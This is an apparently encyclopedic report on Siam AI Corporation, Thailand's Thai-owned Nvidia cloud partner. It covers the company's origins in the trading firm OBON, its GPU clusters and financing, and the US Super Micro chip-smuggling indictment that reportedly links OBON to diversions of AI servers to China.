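# Siam AI Corporation, Thailand's Nvidia cloud partner and its bid to supply sovereign AI computing

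## How Siam AI began and became Nvidia's partner in Thailand, 2024

Siam AI Corporation is a privately held Bangkok company that rents out AI computing power. It trades as Siam.AI Cloud and uses chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors. It presents itself as Thailand's "sovereign" AI cloud, a Thai-owned service on which Thai organisations can build and run AI within the country. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, is a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. The company grew out of a project that OBON Corporation, a Bangkok computer trading firm, made public in May 2024. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified OBON, citing people familiar with the matter, as the unnamed buyer in a US smuggling indictment. No US authority has publicly accused Siam AI, and Ratanaphon denies that it was involved.

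### Chips for rent, and the word "sovereign"

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and running one means multiplying through those numbers for every word of output, so GPUs suit both jobs far better than ordinary processors. They are expensive and use a lot of power, and a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them wired tightly together, so most universities, hospitals and firms would rather rent them. A GPU cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre and sells time on them over a network. It carries the risk, because it pays for the hardware at the start and has to earn the money back before newer chips push rents down. Khaosod English's *NVIDIA CEO’s Thailand Visit Signals Major AI Infrastructure Push* listed AI work, visual-effects rendering and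 large-scale data processing as Siam AI's lines of business.

Nvidia Cloud Partner (NCP) is a commercial status that Nvidia gives to companies in its programme for firms selling cloud computing on its hardware. Partners build to Nvidia's designs and may get new machines early. CMKL University's *The first HGX H200 PoC* credited the partnership with making Siam AI the first in Asia to receive a server with the H200, then Nvidia's newest chip. NCP status carries no government authority, does not exempt a company from US export rules, and does not prove that the company follows them. According to Bloomberg, two official Nvidia partners headquartered in Singapore have drawn government scrutiny over alleged breaches of semiconductor trade rules.

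"Sovereign AI" is a looser term. Writing for Nvidia, Salian, in *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth*, defined it as a country's ability to develop and use AI with domestic computing infrastructure, data and workforces. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, explained the related term "sovereign cloud" as control over where data is stored, how people access it and who oversees it. A country can meet both definitions while buying all its processors from abroad, which benefits Nvidia as a seller of processors.

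Since 2022, US law has required a government licence to export advanced Nvidia AI chips to China. This requirement did not cover Thailand in 2024, so Thai companies could buy chips that Chinese companies could not. Chinese firms are generally allowed to rent time on chips that stay in other countries.

### From OBON's project to a separate company

Siam AI was incorporated in January 2024 with registered capital of 695 million baht, or about $20 million, according to Khaosod English. Registered capital is the amount that shareholders commit to a company. Thai law lets them pay part of it later, so the figure does not show how much cash Siam AI had.

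The project became public about four months later under another company's name. On 3 May 2024 OneAsia (2024), a data-centre operator with roots in Hong Kong, announced that OBON would install Nvidia H100 servers at BKK1, its site in northern Bangkok. The H100 belongs to Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that most AI companies were then trying to buy. OneAsia wrote that the collaboration "empowers OBON to launch Siam AI Cloud". It expected government bodies and companies in fields such as healthcare and education to use the service.

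OBON planned to install several "4K supercomputing clusters" with a capacity of 16,000 petaflops at FP8, a low-precision number format suited to AI calculations. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) OneAsia did not explain "4K", but Nvidia advertises a peak of nearly four petaflops for a single H100 chip at FP8, so the total is consistent with about 4,000 chips. Ratanaphon, speaking as OBON's chief executive, estimated the investment at over $300 million.

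OBON was an unlikely company to spend that much. Thairath's *Thai Company Linked to Smuggling Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) reported that OBON was registered on 26 June 2018 and had registered capital of 100 million baht, roughly $3 million. Its stated business was trading, importing and exporting computers, parts and equipment, and its sole director in May 2026 was Natthapon Ongmorakot. A trading firm may take up new work, and in the May 2024 release OBON described itself as an "innovative AI enterprise" whose experts design custom algorithms and predictive models. The project's estimated cost was about a hundred times OBON's registered capital. Registered capital does not limit what a company can borrow, but the release named no lender or investor.

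The release also gave siam.ai as the address for more information about OBON, although Siam AI was by then a separate legal entity. In July the analyst Saputra (2024) reported in *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* that OBON had signed a multi-megawatt contract to house a GPU cloud at the OneAsia site. The commitments behind "Siam AI Cloud" were therefore still in OBON's name half a year after Siam AI's incorporation.

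Ratanaphon told Bloomberg in 2026 that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI. He was still speaking for OBON in May 2024, so his account can be true only if "launched" refers to an event after Siam AI's incorporation. Bloomberg did not report when he left and could not establish whether the two companies still did business with each other. One person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was among several suppliers of the company's servers.

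It is less clear who owns Siam AI than who runs it. In the launch statement, carried in Kaohoon International's *SIAM.AI CLOUD Launches Thailand’s AI Infrastructure to Drive National Digital Transformation*, Ratanaphon called the company the only "100% Thai-owned" member of Nvidia's programme in Thailand but did not name its owners. Thairath printed OBON's registration details in 2026 but no shareholder list for Siam AI, and Bloomberg did not name any shareholders either. The claim of Thai ownership therefore relies on the company's own statement, and it is unclear whether OBON or the people behind it ever held a stake in Siam AI.

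### Partner status and the December launch

On 9 September 2024 Siam AI announced that it had joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme. The press release's headline called it "Thailand's First NVIDIA Cloud Partner", while the text called it the country's first Thai-owned one (SIAM AI, 2024). Only the second description is safe, because GreenNode, a unit of the Vietnamese internet company VNG and already an Nvidia cloud partner, had opened a large AI cluster in Bangkok that June (GreenNode, 2024). GreenNode was selling GPU time in Thailand before Siam AI announced its partner status, but it could not offer Thai ownership, as Siam AI could.

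According to the September release, Siam AI planned to build its clusters to Nvidia's designs, and a Thai firm, Lightup Total Solution, would install and test the systems. Siam AI also planned to work with the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research centre, to link universities, industry and government. Three days after the release, it delivered a test server with H200 chips to CMKL University in Bangkok. The university said a full H200 cluster would follow "at a future date".

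In December Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Bangkok. On the 4th he joined Ratanaphon on stage at the Park Hyatt hotel for "AI Vision for Thailand". Siam AI hosted the event and used it to launch its H100 cluster. Thaksin attended, as did Dhanin Chearavanont, patriarch of the conglomerate CP Group, and Sarath Ratanavadi, chief executive of Gulf Energy. The Bangkok Post reported that CP and Gulf were both investing heavily in technology, including data centres. The launch was partly ceremonial, because Siam AI was already operating 1,024 H100 chips in September, according to CMKL University. Siam AI did not say in its launch statement which building housed the cluster, or whether these were the machines OBON had planned for BKK1.

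Accounts of what the parties signed that day differ. AFP reported in The Sun that Nvidia "signed a partnership" with Siam AI to build the country's first sovereign cloud. In Nvidia's account, written by Salian, Huang and Ratanaphon put their names on a DGX H200 computer to mark Siam AI's plans to offer H200 chips and the newer Blackwell generation. Siam AI had been an Nvidia partner since September and did not mention a new contract with Nvidia in its launch statement. AFP may well have mistaken the ceremony or the existing partnership for a new deal.

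The best-documented agreement of the day was for data-centre space. Kaohoon International's *GULF Joins Nvidia’s Cloud Partner ‘Siam AI’ to Enhance Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reports that Gulf notified the Stock Exchange of Thailand that GSA Data Center, a joint venture in which it indirectly holds 40%, had signed a master agreement to provide data-centre services to Siam AI. This notice deserves more trust than a stage announcement because listed companies answer to regulators for what they file. A memorandum between Siam AI and Gulf's subsidiary Gulf Edge on AI for energy and telecoms was still in preparation.

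Siam AI also announced partnerships with Mahidol University on drug discovery and genome sequencing, with CMKL University on teaching and research, and with True IDC, a CP Group company, on renting out GPUs. Mahidol is a public university, so a state institution took part as a research partner, but no ministry was among the parties.

The government dealt with Nvidia directly a day earlier, on 3 December, when Huang met Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra. Her office said afterwards that Nvidia was ready to help develop Thailand's AI infrastructure and share technical expertise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thailand Enlists Nvidia Help to Build AI Capacity as CEO Visits* (2024). AFP's *Nvidia to support AI development in Thailand* (2024) reported that Nvidia had also agreed to support more than 50 start-ups and invest in AI training at universities.

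The Nation's *Paetongtarn eyes tie-up with Nvidia to turn Thailand into AI hub* (2024) cited the government spokesman, Jirayu Houngsub, as saying that Nvidia and the Digital Economy and Society Ministry had signed a memorandum of understanding at the meeting. It did not name Siam AI as a signatory. Nvidia's article describes only discussions in Bangkok, although it reports an agreement that Nvidia signed in Hanoi the same week. In the readout that The Story Thailand published, Nvidia was willing to "explore" collaboration on AI education and training. The memorandum may exist, but the evidence for it is one spokesman's remark.

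### What tied the company to the Thai state

The Bangkok Post reported shortly before the launch that Ratanaphon is the son of Yaowaret Shinawatra, Thaksin's younger sister. Paetongtarn, the prime minister who received Huang on 3 December, is Thaksin's daughter and therefore a first cousin of Ratanaphon, who shared a stage with Huang the next day. Thaksin's presence in the room made the family connection plain.

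On 29 January 2025, the Board of Investment, the Thai agency that grants incentives to investors, approved "investment privileges" for projects worth a total of 170.5 billion baht, according to its announcement, *Thailand BOI Approves Investments Worth A Total of US$5 Billion* (2025). Siam AI's planned AI cloud accounted for 3.25 billion baht, less than 2% of the total, while a TikTok data-hosting project accounted for 126.8 billion. In the announcement, the board's secretary general, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, named both companies and called their investments "a significant step" for Thailand's digital and AI infrastructure.

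Such privileges usually mean relief from corporate tax and import duty, which is valuable to a company that imports expensive servers. They are not a payment, and the board grants them to both foreign and Thai firms. The approval came while Ratanaphon's cousin headed the government, which invites suspicion, but nothing in the board's announcement suggests that Siam AI received special terms.

There is no record of a government contract to buy computing from Siam AI, or of state funding for the company. The closest arrangement is a June 2025 memorandum with the National Science and Technology Development Agency, NECTEC's parent body, to develop a Thai large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Tie-up to develop Thai large language model* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reported that Siam AI was backing the work with 300 million baht. Press coverage sometimes calls the company a "national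 champion", but that reputation rests on a family name, a well-photographed launch and a tax incentive.

The political part of that reputation has since lost much of its value. Thailand's Constitutional Court removed Paetongtarn from office in August 2025, and parliament chose Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of a different party, to succeed her. A new finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, chaired the Board of Investment's first meeting of 2026, according to w.media's *Thailand approves 7 new data centers valued at US$ 3.1 billion*. Narit was still secretary general of the board, which had endorsed Siam AI. The projects it approved that day included a $200 million one by Freyr, another Nvidia Cloud Partner. Freyr has installed newer Blackwell machines in Thailand, according to w.media's *Ready for Service*.

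### The case for a Thai-owned cloud

Huang told the audience at the launch that Thailand's data records the knowledge, history, culture and common sense of its people, and that "it belongs to the Thai people. It is your natural resource". He argued that a country that leaves others to process its data lets them take the value. He compared AI to energy and communications, which every citizen, business and school comes to depend on, and said Thailand was not behind because all countries were starting from the same point. He said it needed an AI supercomputer and people trained to use it. The Bangkok Post also reported him as saying that AI infrastructure often costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas OBON had estimated seven months earlier that its project would cost over $300 million.

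Ratanaphon emphasized ownership, saying that as the only wholly Thai-owned partner, Siam AI had a "unique responsibility" to establish the country's sovereign capabilities in AI. The launch statement promised skilled jobs, local intellectual property and less dependence on foreign technology services. Bangkok Post's *Siam.AI to invest B70bn to expand Thailand AI infrastructure* reports that the company went further early in 2025, promising computing power "without reliance on foreign cloud providers".

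Some of this is sound. Local computing helps a bank score credit in real time, an example that Supparat Singhara Na Ayutthaya, of the Dubai data-centre company Edgnex, gave the Bangkok Post. Thai ownership also has a legal advantage. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over data even when it is stored abroad, but a Thai company with no business in the United States is much harder to compel. Siam AI's rivals for the sovereign market were working with American companies, Gulf Edge with Google Cloud and the phone operator Advanced Info Service with Oracle.

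The economic promise is weaker. Panutat Tejasen, an early Thai AI developer, told the same newspaper that new data centres had done little for local developers because cloud prices had not come down. He expected the investment to raise GDP and electricity demand, but not to create the deep local supply chain that car factories had brought to Thailand. Djitt Laowattana, who founded a robotics institute at a Bangkok university, was more hopeful, but he saw the opportunity in applications such as healthcare and sensors and said the country lacks the talent for semiconductors.

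Siam AI's claim to be independent of foreign suppliers is its weakest. Its management is Thai and, according to the company, so are its shareholders. The machines are in Thailand, under Thai law, and the company decides who may use them. It can also use a Thai language model, OpenThaiGPT. But almost everything else comes from abroad. Nvidia designs the chips and supplies the software that runs on them. NVIDIA's *Transforming Thailand's Tourism With AI-Powered Assistance* listed five Nvidia products and an Indian contractor, Wipro, for Siam AI's AI tourism assistant. The storage comes from an American supplier, DDN, which describes itself as "at the core" of Siam AI's infrastructure. The buildings also belong to other companies. OBON's project was to be housed in OneAsia's data centre, and Siam AI chose the Thai arm of a Singaporean operator to house its first Blackwell order.

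US re-export rules apply to a controlled chip even after it has been bought and installed, so a Thai owner who wants to send one on to China still needs Washington's permission. In May 2026 Siam AI declared its commitment to "all applicable US export and re-export control laws", Bloomberg reported. The supply of new chips can also stop for reasons that no one in Bangkok controls. In November 2026 Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) reported that tighter US controls were disrupting shipments to the region, and its *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other hardware partners to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers. Such a halt does not switch off machines already running in Thailand, but a cloud company that has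 built its whole service around Nvidia cannot get new Nvidia chips to replace them as they age.

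## Chips, money and customers, 2025 to 2026

How much a delivery halt hurts Siam AI depends on how many chips it had already installed. Its announcements range from a cluster of Hopper chips to a 48-rack order of Blackwell machines, with less evidence for the newer machines. In the table, "running" means someone outside the company has described the system in use, and "delivered" means there is a report of its arrival.

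| System | Announced | Number | Site and host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 clusters (OBON's plan) | May 2024 | About 4,000 chips | BKK1, OneAsia | Announced |
| H100 cluster | September 2024 | 1,024 chips | Undisclosed | Running |
| H200 test server | September 2024 | One server | CMKL University | Delivered |
| H200 cluster | September 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced |
| DGX B200 | Early 2025 | 8 or 64 chips | Undisclosed | Delivered |
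| GB200 NVL72 | February 2025 | 48 racks, 3,456 chips | STT Bangkok 1, STT GDC | Two racks delivered, 46 announced |
| B300 | Early 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced |

### The Hopper chips and the first Blackwell servers

The evidence is strongest for the H100 cluster. CMKL University's figure of 1,024 chips is close to the 1,000 GPUs that DDN, Siam AI's storage supplier, gives for the company's first cluster in an undated account. NVIDIA also describes software running on H100s for Siam AI. Both suppliers were using Siam AI to promote their products, so their praise is weak evidence, but they had no obvious reason to invent a cluster this modest.

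The "4K" in OBON's plan for the OneAsia site probably meant 4,096 chips, four times the 1,024 that Siam AI had in use. Siam AI may have been running the first of four equal blocks, although no source places its cluster in that building. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 1,024 chips in use needed little more than one megawatt. The planned 4,096 would have needed about five megawatts, which is consistent with the "multi-megawatt" contract that Saputra reported.

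The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. Apart from CMKL's test server, Siam AI's H200 service was still only a plan in January 2025, according to Structure Research's *Thailand’s SIAM.AI Cloud expanding NVIDIA-based GPU cloud portfolio*. There is no public record that a full cluster opened.

Early in 2025 Siam AI announced that it had received the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell chips, according to Kaohoon International's *Siam AI Becomes the First to Receive NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPU*. It is unclear how many it bought. Kaohoon International's *Siam AI Plans THB70 Billion Investment to Expand AI Infrastructure* reported a purchase of eight, with 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, at 11 million baht (about $320,000) each. The price suggests eight servers, with 64 chips in total, because it is plausible for a server but far too high for one chip. However, the report could also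 describe a single server, which has eight chips and 1.4 terabytes in total. Either way, the purchase was small compared with the H100 cluster.

### How a GB200 NVL72 rack works

The large order was for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 36 GB200 modules. Each module joins two Blackwell GPUs to one general-purpose Nvidia processor, so the rack has 72 GPUs. A large AI model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split it across many GPUs, which must exchange partial results at every step. Between ordinary eight-GPU servers, this data crosses a comparatively slow network, and the GPUs sit idle while they wait. Switches inside the NVL72 link every GPU to every other at 1.8 terabytes a second, so software can treat all 72 as one very large GPU.

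The links are copper cables, which carry signals at that speed only over a short distance, so the chips have to sit close together and all their heat comes out of one cabinet. The Nation's *ETIX Launches Thailand's First Next-Gen GPU Systems, Paving Way for AI Boom* (2025) put the power density of another new GPU system in Bangkok at 132 kilowatts a rack, compared with about 4 for a conventional one. Air cooling reaches its limit at 20 to 30 kilowatts, according to STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Unveils Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Showcase in Thailand* (2025), whereas direct-to-chip liquid cooling can handle at least 150. Direct-to-chip systems pump coolant through metal plates on the processors, and pipes carry the heat away.

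STT GDC, a Singaporean operator, had this equipment at its STT Bangkok 1 site, and the Bangkok Post reported that the racks were hosted there because of the liquid cooling. At 132 kilowatts each, 48 racks would draw about 6.3 megawatts. STT GDC says the building has a capacity of over 23 megawatts, so it could physically have held the order, though roughly a quarter of the capacity is a lot for one customer.

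### How many racks arrived

Ratanaphon said in February 2025 that Siam AI had "already invested" 10 billion baht, or about $300 million, and the Bangkok Post reported that 7 billion of this had gone into the GB200 system. Kaohoon International reported that only two units had arrived, and that the company aimed to import the other 46 before May. Two racks hold 144 GPUs and would have cost about 400 million baht even at the highest price Kaohoon International gave for a single item. Siam AI had therefore probably committed most of the 10 billion baht but not yet paid it.

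Siam AI seems to have installed the first racks. Shih (2025), in *Siam AI stands up Blackwell-based cloud node*, reported on 24 February that the company had set up a node at STT Bangkok 1. In April, STT GDC said AI clusters and liquid cooling were already operating there for unnamed "live AI customers". No public record shows that the remaining 46 racks arrived.

Siam AI's claims to be first are inconsistent. In its B200 statement, the company called itself the first in Southeast Asia to receive the machine and, a few paragraphs later, the first in Asia. The Bangkok Post reported that it was the first Nvidia cloud partner in Asia to receive the GB200, while Kaohoon International called it only "one of the first" in Southeast Asia. GAIB (2025), a crypto firm that agreed to finance some of its chips, called it the first sovereign Nvidia Cloud Partner in Asia. But a data-centre manager told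 the Bangkok Post that Thailand was only the third country in Southeast Asia to have an Nvidia cloud partner.

Rival companies later made claims that are hard to reconcile with a complete 48-rack installation. In October 2025 the data-centre operator ETIX announced what it called Thailand's first deployment of next-generation GPU systems, The Nation reported. ETIX had an interest in promoting itself and did not say which chips it meant, but the claim would have been odd if Siam AI had been running 3,456 Blackwell chips in the same city since May. In August 2026 w.media described Freyr as the first Nvidia Cloud Partner to put B300 and GB300 machines, the next version of Blackwell, into service in Thailand. Siam AI had planned to move to the B300 in the second half of 2025. If w.media was right, Siam AI had no B300 system in service before Freyr did.

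### The 70 billion baht plan

Alongside the GB200 order, Siam AI announced that it would invest 70 billion baht, about $2 billion, in AI infrastructure during 2025. Kaohoon International reported that the sum excluded the company's SiamGPT chatbot and robotics business. Siam AI published no breakdown and did not say whether the 70 billion included the 10 billion "already invested", or how much would come from loans, shareholders, partners or customers' advance payments.

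The announced racks account for only a small part of the total. Kaohoon International put the cost of a GB200 at about 100 million baht for the module, 150 million for server equipment and 200 million for network and installation. If each figure includes the one before, 48 racks cost 7.2 billion baht with their server equipment and 9.6 billion fully installed. Those totals are close to the 7 billion and 10 billion that the Bangkok Post reported. If the three costs are separate, each rack costs 450 million baht and the order comes to 21.6 billion, which matches neither figure. The cumulative reading is therefore much more likely, and it leaves about 60 billion baht that no announced purchase accounts for.

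At the same price, 60 billion baht would buy about 300 more racks with more than 21,000 GPUs. They would need around 40 megawatts, far more than STT Bangkok 1 can supply. Some of the money was presumably for buildings, because Siam AI was preparing to look for partners to build data centres totalling 200 megawatts, half in a first phase. Digital Edge and B.Grimm Power borrowed $880 million for a 100-megawatt campus near Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026). That loan was the largest ever for a Thai data-centre project, and it would cover nearly half of Siam AI's 60 billion baht plan for a single year.

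Gulf, the country's largest power producer, planned to spend up to 140 billion baht on data centres and other infrastructure over five years, or 28 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Thailand’s Richest Man Plans $4.3 Billion Expansion Amid AI Boom* (2026). Siam AI, with registered capital of 695 million baht, proposed to spend 70 billion baht, two and a half times that annual amount. This figure appears to be the value of everything the company hoped to build with other people's money. The only part known to have official approval was a 3.25 billion baht project backed by the Board of Investment. The Bangkok Post reported that the project was in Chonburi and Pathum Thani provinces.

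Ratanaphon expected the 7 billion baht GB200 investment to pay for itself within 18 months. The investment works out to about $60,000 for each of the 3,456 GPUs. To recover that in 18 months, Siam AI would have to earn roughly $4.50 per GPU every hour, before paying for electricity, hosting or interest. If the GPUs were in use only 70% of the time, it would have to charge about $6.50 for each hour of use. A company with long contracts might manage this, but Siam AI announced none. If all the racks had started running in May 2025, they would have been due to break even around November 2026.

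### The Dubai partner

The likely partner for the first 100 megawatts was Damac, a Dubai group, according to an unnamed source in the Bangkok Post. Its data-centre subsidiary, EDGNEX, had already signed a memorandum of understanding with Siam AI, according to DC Post MEA's *UAE Headquartered EDGNEX And Siam.AI To Advance AI-driven Cloud Computing In Thailand* (10 December 2024). The announcement, carried by Zawya, mentioned placing GPUs in EDGNEX's data centres and serving businesses and government agencies, but gave no price, number of chips or timetable.

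Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Siam AI had planned to acquire Nvidia chips jointly with an unnamed Dubai partner. EDGNEX is the obvious candidate, but its announcement mentions no joint purchase, so Bloomberg may have meant a later or fuller agreement. EDGNEX was running a $2 billion investment programme at the time, about the size of Siam AI's plan for 2025 but spread across several countries. There is no public sign that the two companies bought chips or began constructing a building together.

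The master agreement with GSA Data Center, Gulf's joint venture, was firmer than a memorandum. Master agreements usually set the terms for later orders, and Gulf's notice, as Kaohoon International reported it, did not specify capacity or price.

### Borrowing against chips

Thai companies must file accounts every year, but neither Siam AI's announcements nor the press coverage of its plans gives its revenue, profit or total debt. The only outside financing with a named source and amount is a $30 million deal to fund GPU purchases, which GAIB announced in a sponsored press release in September 2025.

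GAIB raises money from cryptocurrency investors, who deposit dollar-linked digital coins and receive tokens. It puts part of the pool into financing agreements secured by GPUs. Borrowers' repayments raise the value of a second token, which investors get by locking up the first. If a borrower defaults, GAIB can sell the chips or hand them to another operator. 0xjacobzhao's *GAIB Research Report* lists the Siam AI deal among those GAIB had funded by 7 October 2025, at a return of 15% a year. That is within the report's 10 to 20% range for GAIB's fixed-interest loans and far below the returns on its revenue-sharing deals, so Siam AI probably took on debt that costs it at least $4.5 million a year in interest.

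The rate is high for a loan secured on equipment. GAIB's explanation was that banks are too slow and rigid for fast-growing data centres, and Ratanaphon said the money let Siam AI secure GPUs as quickly as customers demanded. But 0xjacobzhao wrote that strong borrowers can usually get cheaper loans from banks, so token financing tends to attract smaller companies with a higher risk of default. The $30 million would pay for about five installed GB200 racks, or 360 chips. It equals about 1.5% of the 70 billion baht plan, and Siam AI was raising it in September of the year in which it had meant to spend the full 70 billion.

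### Who uses the computers

Kaohoon International reported that Siam AI's customers in early 2025 were mostly "large hyper-scale organizations", meaning companies with very large computing operations, but it named none. The uses that Siam AI publicises are Thai, and many involve public bodies.

The best documented is Sukjai, a tourism assistant named after the mascot of the Tourism Authority of Thailand. Siam AI built it with Wipro, using the authority's data. According to NVIDIA, a program collects tourism information, cuts it into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a visitor asks a question in Thai or English, the system finds the passages closest in meaning, and a language model uses them to write the answer. This method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, lets staff update facts without retraining the model. Wipro also generated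 artificial question-and-answer pairs in Thai to adapt the model to the subject. NVIDIA reported that this improved accuracy, but did not give test scores or the number of users.

According to NVIDIA, Sukjai uses Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from the American company Meta. At the December 2024 launch, Siam AI said it had built its tourism model on OpenThaiGPT, Kaohoon International reported. The company may have switched models or combined them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, which fits on two H100s. Even with extra copies for the high season, Sukjai would use a small fraction of a 1,024-chip cluster.

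Medical research could use far more computing power. DDN listed genome sequencing, drug discovery and medical language models among the platform's uses. These fit the partnership with Mahidol University, whose medical faculties run large teaching hospitals. Neither DDN nor Siam AI described a finished medical product or named a hospital using one. The partnership with CMKL gives students and researchers access to the machines. Siam AI has also presented an emergency call system that turns speech into text, processes the request with a language model and speaks the reply, but it did not name an emergency service that had adopted the system. DDN presented smart-city work as an aim.

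Siam AI agreed in 2025 to put 300 million baht toward a Thai language model, and training one also takes a lot of computing power. But because Siam AI is funding the project, it adds to the company's costs before it brings in any revenue. The income to pay for the Blackwell order would have to come mainly from customers that Siam AI has not identified.

### In operation by late 2026

There is some evidence that Siam AI received about 1,200 GPUs: the 1,024 H100s, 144 chips in two GB200 racks, and the few B200s and H200s. Only the H100s have a documented workload. The total may be higher, because GAIB's money could have paid for several hundred more and a private company doesn't have to announce what it installs. In May 2026 Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that Siam AI "imports GPUs for our own use", but did not give a number.

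Even the full GB200 order would no longer stand out in Thailand. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* reported that DataSection, a Japanese company, planned to install the chips near Bangkok for a single American customer. If any of Siam AI's 46 remaining racks were still on order in November 2026, they were subject to the halt on Nvidia server deliveries that Thailand Business News reported that month.

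## The US smuggling case and the link through OBON, 2024 to 2026

Siam AI appears in reports about chip smuggling because of OBON, the trading firm that launched its project. OBON is the suspected buyer in a US case that Bloomberg called by far the most significant crackdown on such smuggling since the export limits of 2022. The defendants are three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro Computer, and neither OBON nor Siam AI faces charges.

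### The indictment

On 19 March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York unsealed the indictment in United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun (1:26-cr-00100). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The office's announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, lists three charges against each man: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the U.S. government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

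Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

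A sale for real use in Thailand needed no US licence at the time. The alleged scheme therefore depended on persuading Super Micro's compliance staff, and later the US government, that Company-1 was the end user, the organisation that would run the machines.

The $2.5 billion in most headlines is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of them were diverted to China over the whole period, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. In their announcement, they do not give a total or say how many servers, if any, stayed in Southeast Asia.

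### From the first large orders to the hold on shipments

The alleged conspiracy began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In the quarter ending June 2024, Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue, and at one point it was Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer. The rapid growth prompted Super Micro to audit Company-1 in October 2024 and pause shipments.

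The compliance team stopped shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The $510 million of alleged diversions took place between late April and mid-May, and were worth more than five times Company-1's purchases in the June 2024 quarter. If Company-1 was in Thailand, it had a reason to hurry, because the United States was about to require permits for AI chip sales there, under a rule the Trump administration scrapped before it took effect.

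Super Micro's staff returned for another audit in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

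Data center space for $2.5 billion of servers would have been hard to find in Bangkok. At about $320,000 for an eight-GPU server, the likely price of Siam AI's own Blackwell machines, that sum would buy roughly 7,800 servers with more than 60,000 GPUs. They would draw close to 80 megawatts, more than three times the capacity of STT Bangkok 1, which Siam AI chose for its GB200 racks. OBON's announced project at the OneAsia site would have used about 4,000 GPUs, about a fifteenth of the total.

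Several days after the August audit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, requested a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The request was still in effect when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026. Thairath described the request as an order for a complete suspension, which is stronger than Bloomberg's account.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

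### How Bloomberg identified OBON

The indictment does not name Company-1. On 8 May 2026, Bloomberg identified it as OBON, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several end customers. The US Attorney's Office and BIS declined to comment. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. The phone number on its website was disconnected, nobody answered an email, and staff at its office building turned a reporter away.

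Bloomberg also had evidence independent of its sources, in import records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. The records show that OBON's purchases under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of Super Micro's pause in October 2024, rose steeply in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August audit. Company-1's dealings with Super Micro followed much the same pattern.

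That is good support for the identification, though not proof. The permit rule gave every buyer in Thailand the same reason to import in the spring of 2025, so the rise in those months is weaker evidence than the earlier fall. The records also cover only goods entering Thailand, so they cannot show whether the servers later left.

The claim about Alibaba is weaker because it comes only from the unnamed sources. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any broker in the case, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. It is known to rent chips in other countries, which US law generally allows.

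On 1 June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia that reports "suggested" a diversion to Alibaba through OBON (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She called OBON an affiliate of "One Belt One Network Holdings", citing the Bangkok Post. Her letter relied on press coverage for both points, so it does not independently confirm Bloomberg's account. It did not mention Siam AI.

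### What connects OBON with Siam AI

The suspected smuggler in Bloomberg's article is OBON. The article opened by calling it "a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort", which a reader could easily take to mean Siam AI. Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that Siam AI "is not involved in this". The case for a connection rests on the two companies' shared history and on one possible supply relationship.

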